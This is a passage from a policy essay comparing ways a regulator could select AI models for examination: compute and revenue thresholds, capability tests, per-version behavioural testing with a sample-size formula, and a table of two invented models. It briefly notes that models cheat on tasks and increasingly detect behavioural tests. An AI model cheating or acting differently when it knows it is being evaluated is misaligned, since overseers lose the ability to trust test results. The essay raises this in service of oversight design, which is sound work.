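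The evidence for direct testing is good. Scores on a few ordinary tests predicted scores on other capability tests better than compute or release date did. But capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. A margin makes sense because a test can badly underestimate a model's capability if the software around the model is too simple.

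Tests also can't be run until a model has been trained, and by then its developer may already be using it internally. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A regulator would have to keep replacing its tests, and each change would make new results somewhat less comparable with earlier ones.

### Regulating developers

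A law can apply to companies above a certain size and cover everything they build. California and New York already use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to decide which developers face the heaviest duties, though in both states the developer must also have a model above the compute threshold.

This approach can cover models that a company never releases. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve represents a system the company uses internally, so a rule that applied only at release would miss it. A model's developer is also a better predictor than its release date of how often it cheats.

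Some safety measures make sense only for a whole company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In its recent assessment of Anthropic, METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

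Anthropic's draft bill would have legally required outside evaluation. Evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

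Regulating by company size would miss a dangerous model built by a small company, for instance by distilling a larger one. A training-cost threshold, like the $100 million in SB 1047, would also go out of date faster than a compute threshold. If each year hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the cost of that capability falls 4.5-fold a year. A capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.1 million in three years.

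### Testing the behaviour of every version

None of these methods shows whether a model will refuse a harmful request or cheat on a task. To find out, a regulator could require behavioural tests of every version, counting any change to a model's instructions or filters as a new version, and compare the results with those of the previous version. The periodic evaluations in Anthropic's draft bill would provide some of this testing. Repeated testing is useful because newer versions sometimes behave worse than the ones they replace, and developers often change a model after release.

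The number of test prompts depends on how small a change the regulator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the violation rate from p1 to p2, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 prompts per version, while detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% takes about 11,000. Using the same prompts for both versions could reduce these numbers, but the regulator would need new prompts from time to time so that developers couldn't train on them.

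The main weakness of behavioural tests is that models increasingly detect them. Simulating real conversations helps, but it works best with private data that only the developer has. Behavioural tests are also a poor guide to how people will use an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its tendency to refuse.

### Two invented models

The options would lead a regulator to examine different models. Suppose that in late 2026 a small start-up with $30 million in revenue releases a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises and carries out 12% of harmful requests. A company with $50 billion in revenue still offers a model from late 2023, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which solves 8% of the exercises and carries out 55% of harmful requests. The table shows how an example of each rule would treat the two models in late 2026, with scheduled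 thresholds that started at 10^25 FLOP in late 2023.

| Option | Example rule | Small new model | Large old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled threshold, rising | Above 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Not examined | Not examined |
| Scheduled threshold, falling | Above 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | Examined | Examined |
| Relative to the frontier | At least a tenth of the largest run, here 10^27 FLOP | Not examined | Not examined |
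| Effective compute | Above 10^25 FLOP in late-2023 terms | Examined (1.4 × 10^25) | Examined (4 × 10^25) |
| Capability test | Solves more than 40% of the hacking exercises | Examined | Not examined |
| Developer size | Revenue above $500 million | Not examined | Examined |
| Behavioural test of every version | Carries out at most 20% of harmful requests | Tested, passes | Tested, fails |

Only the capability test flags the new model, which is better at hacking. The behavioural test flags the old model instead, because it is more willing to help with an attack, even though it is much less able to. If the new model's weights are public, its good behaviour offers little protection.

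A regulator could use training compute and release date together to decide which models to test first for hacking ability. A developer knows both in advance, at least roughly. A filter for dangerous capability can tolerate some errors because a proper examination follows, but it should err towards selecting too many models, since a model it misses may never be examined.

Only tests of the version that people will use can provide assurance that it behaves well, because models released within days of each other can behave very differently.
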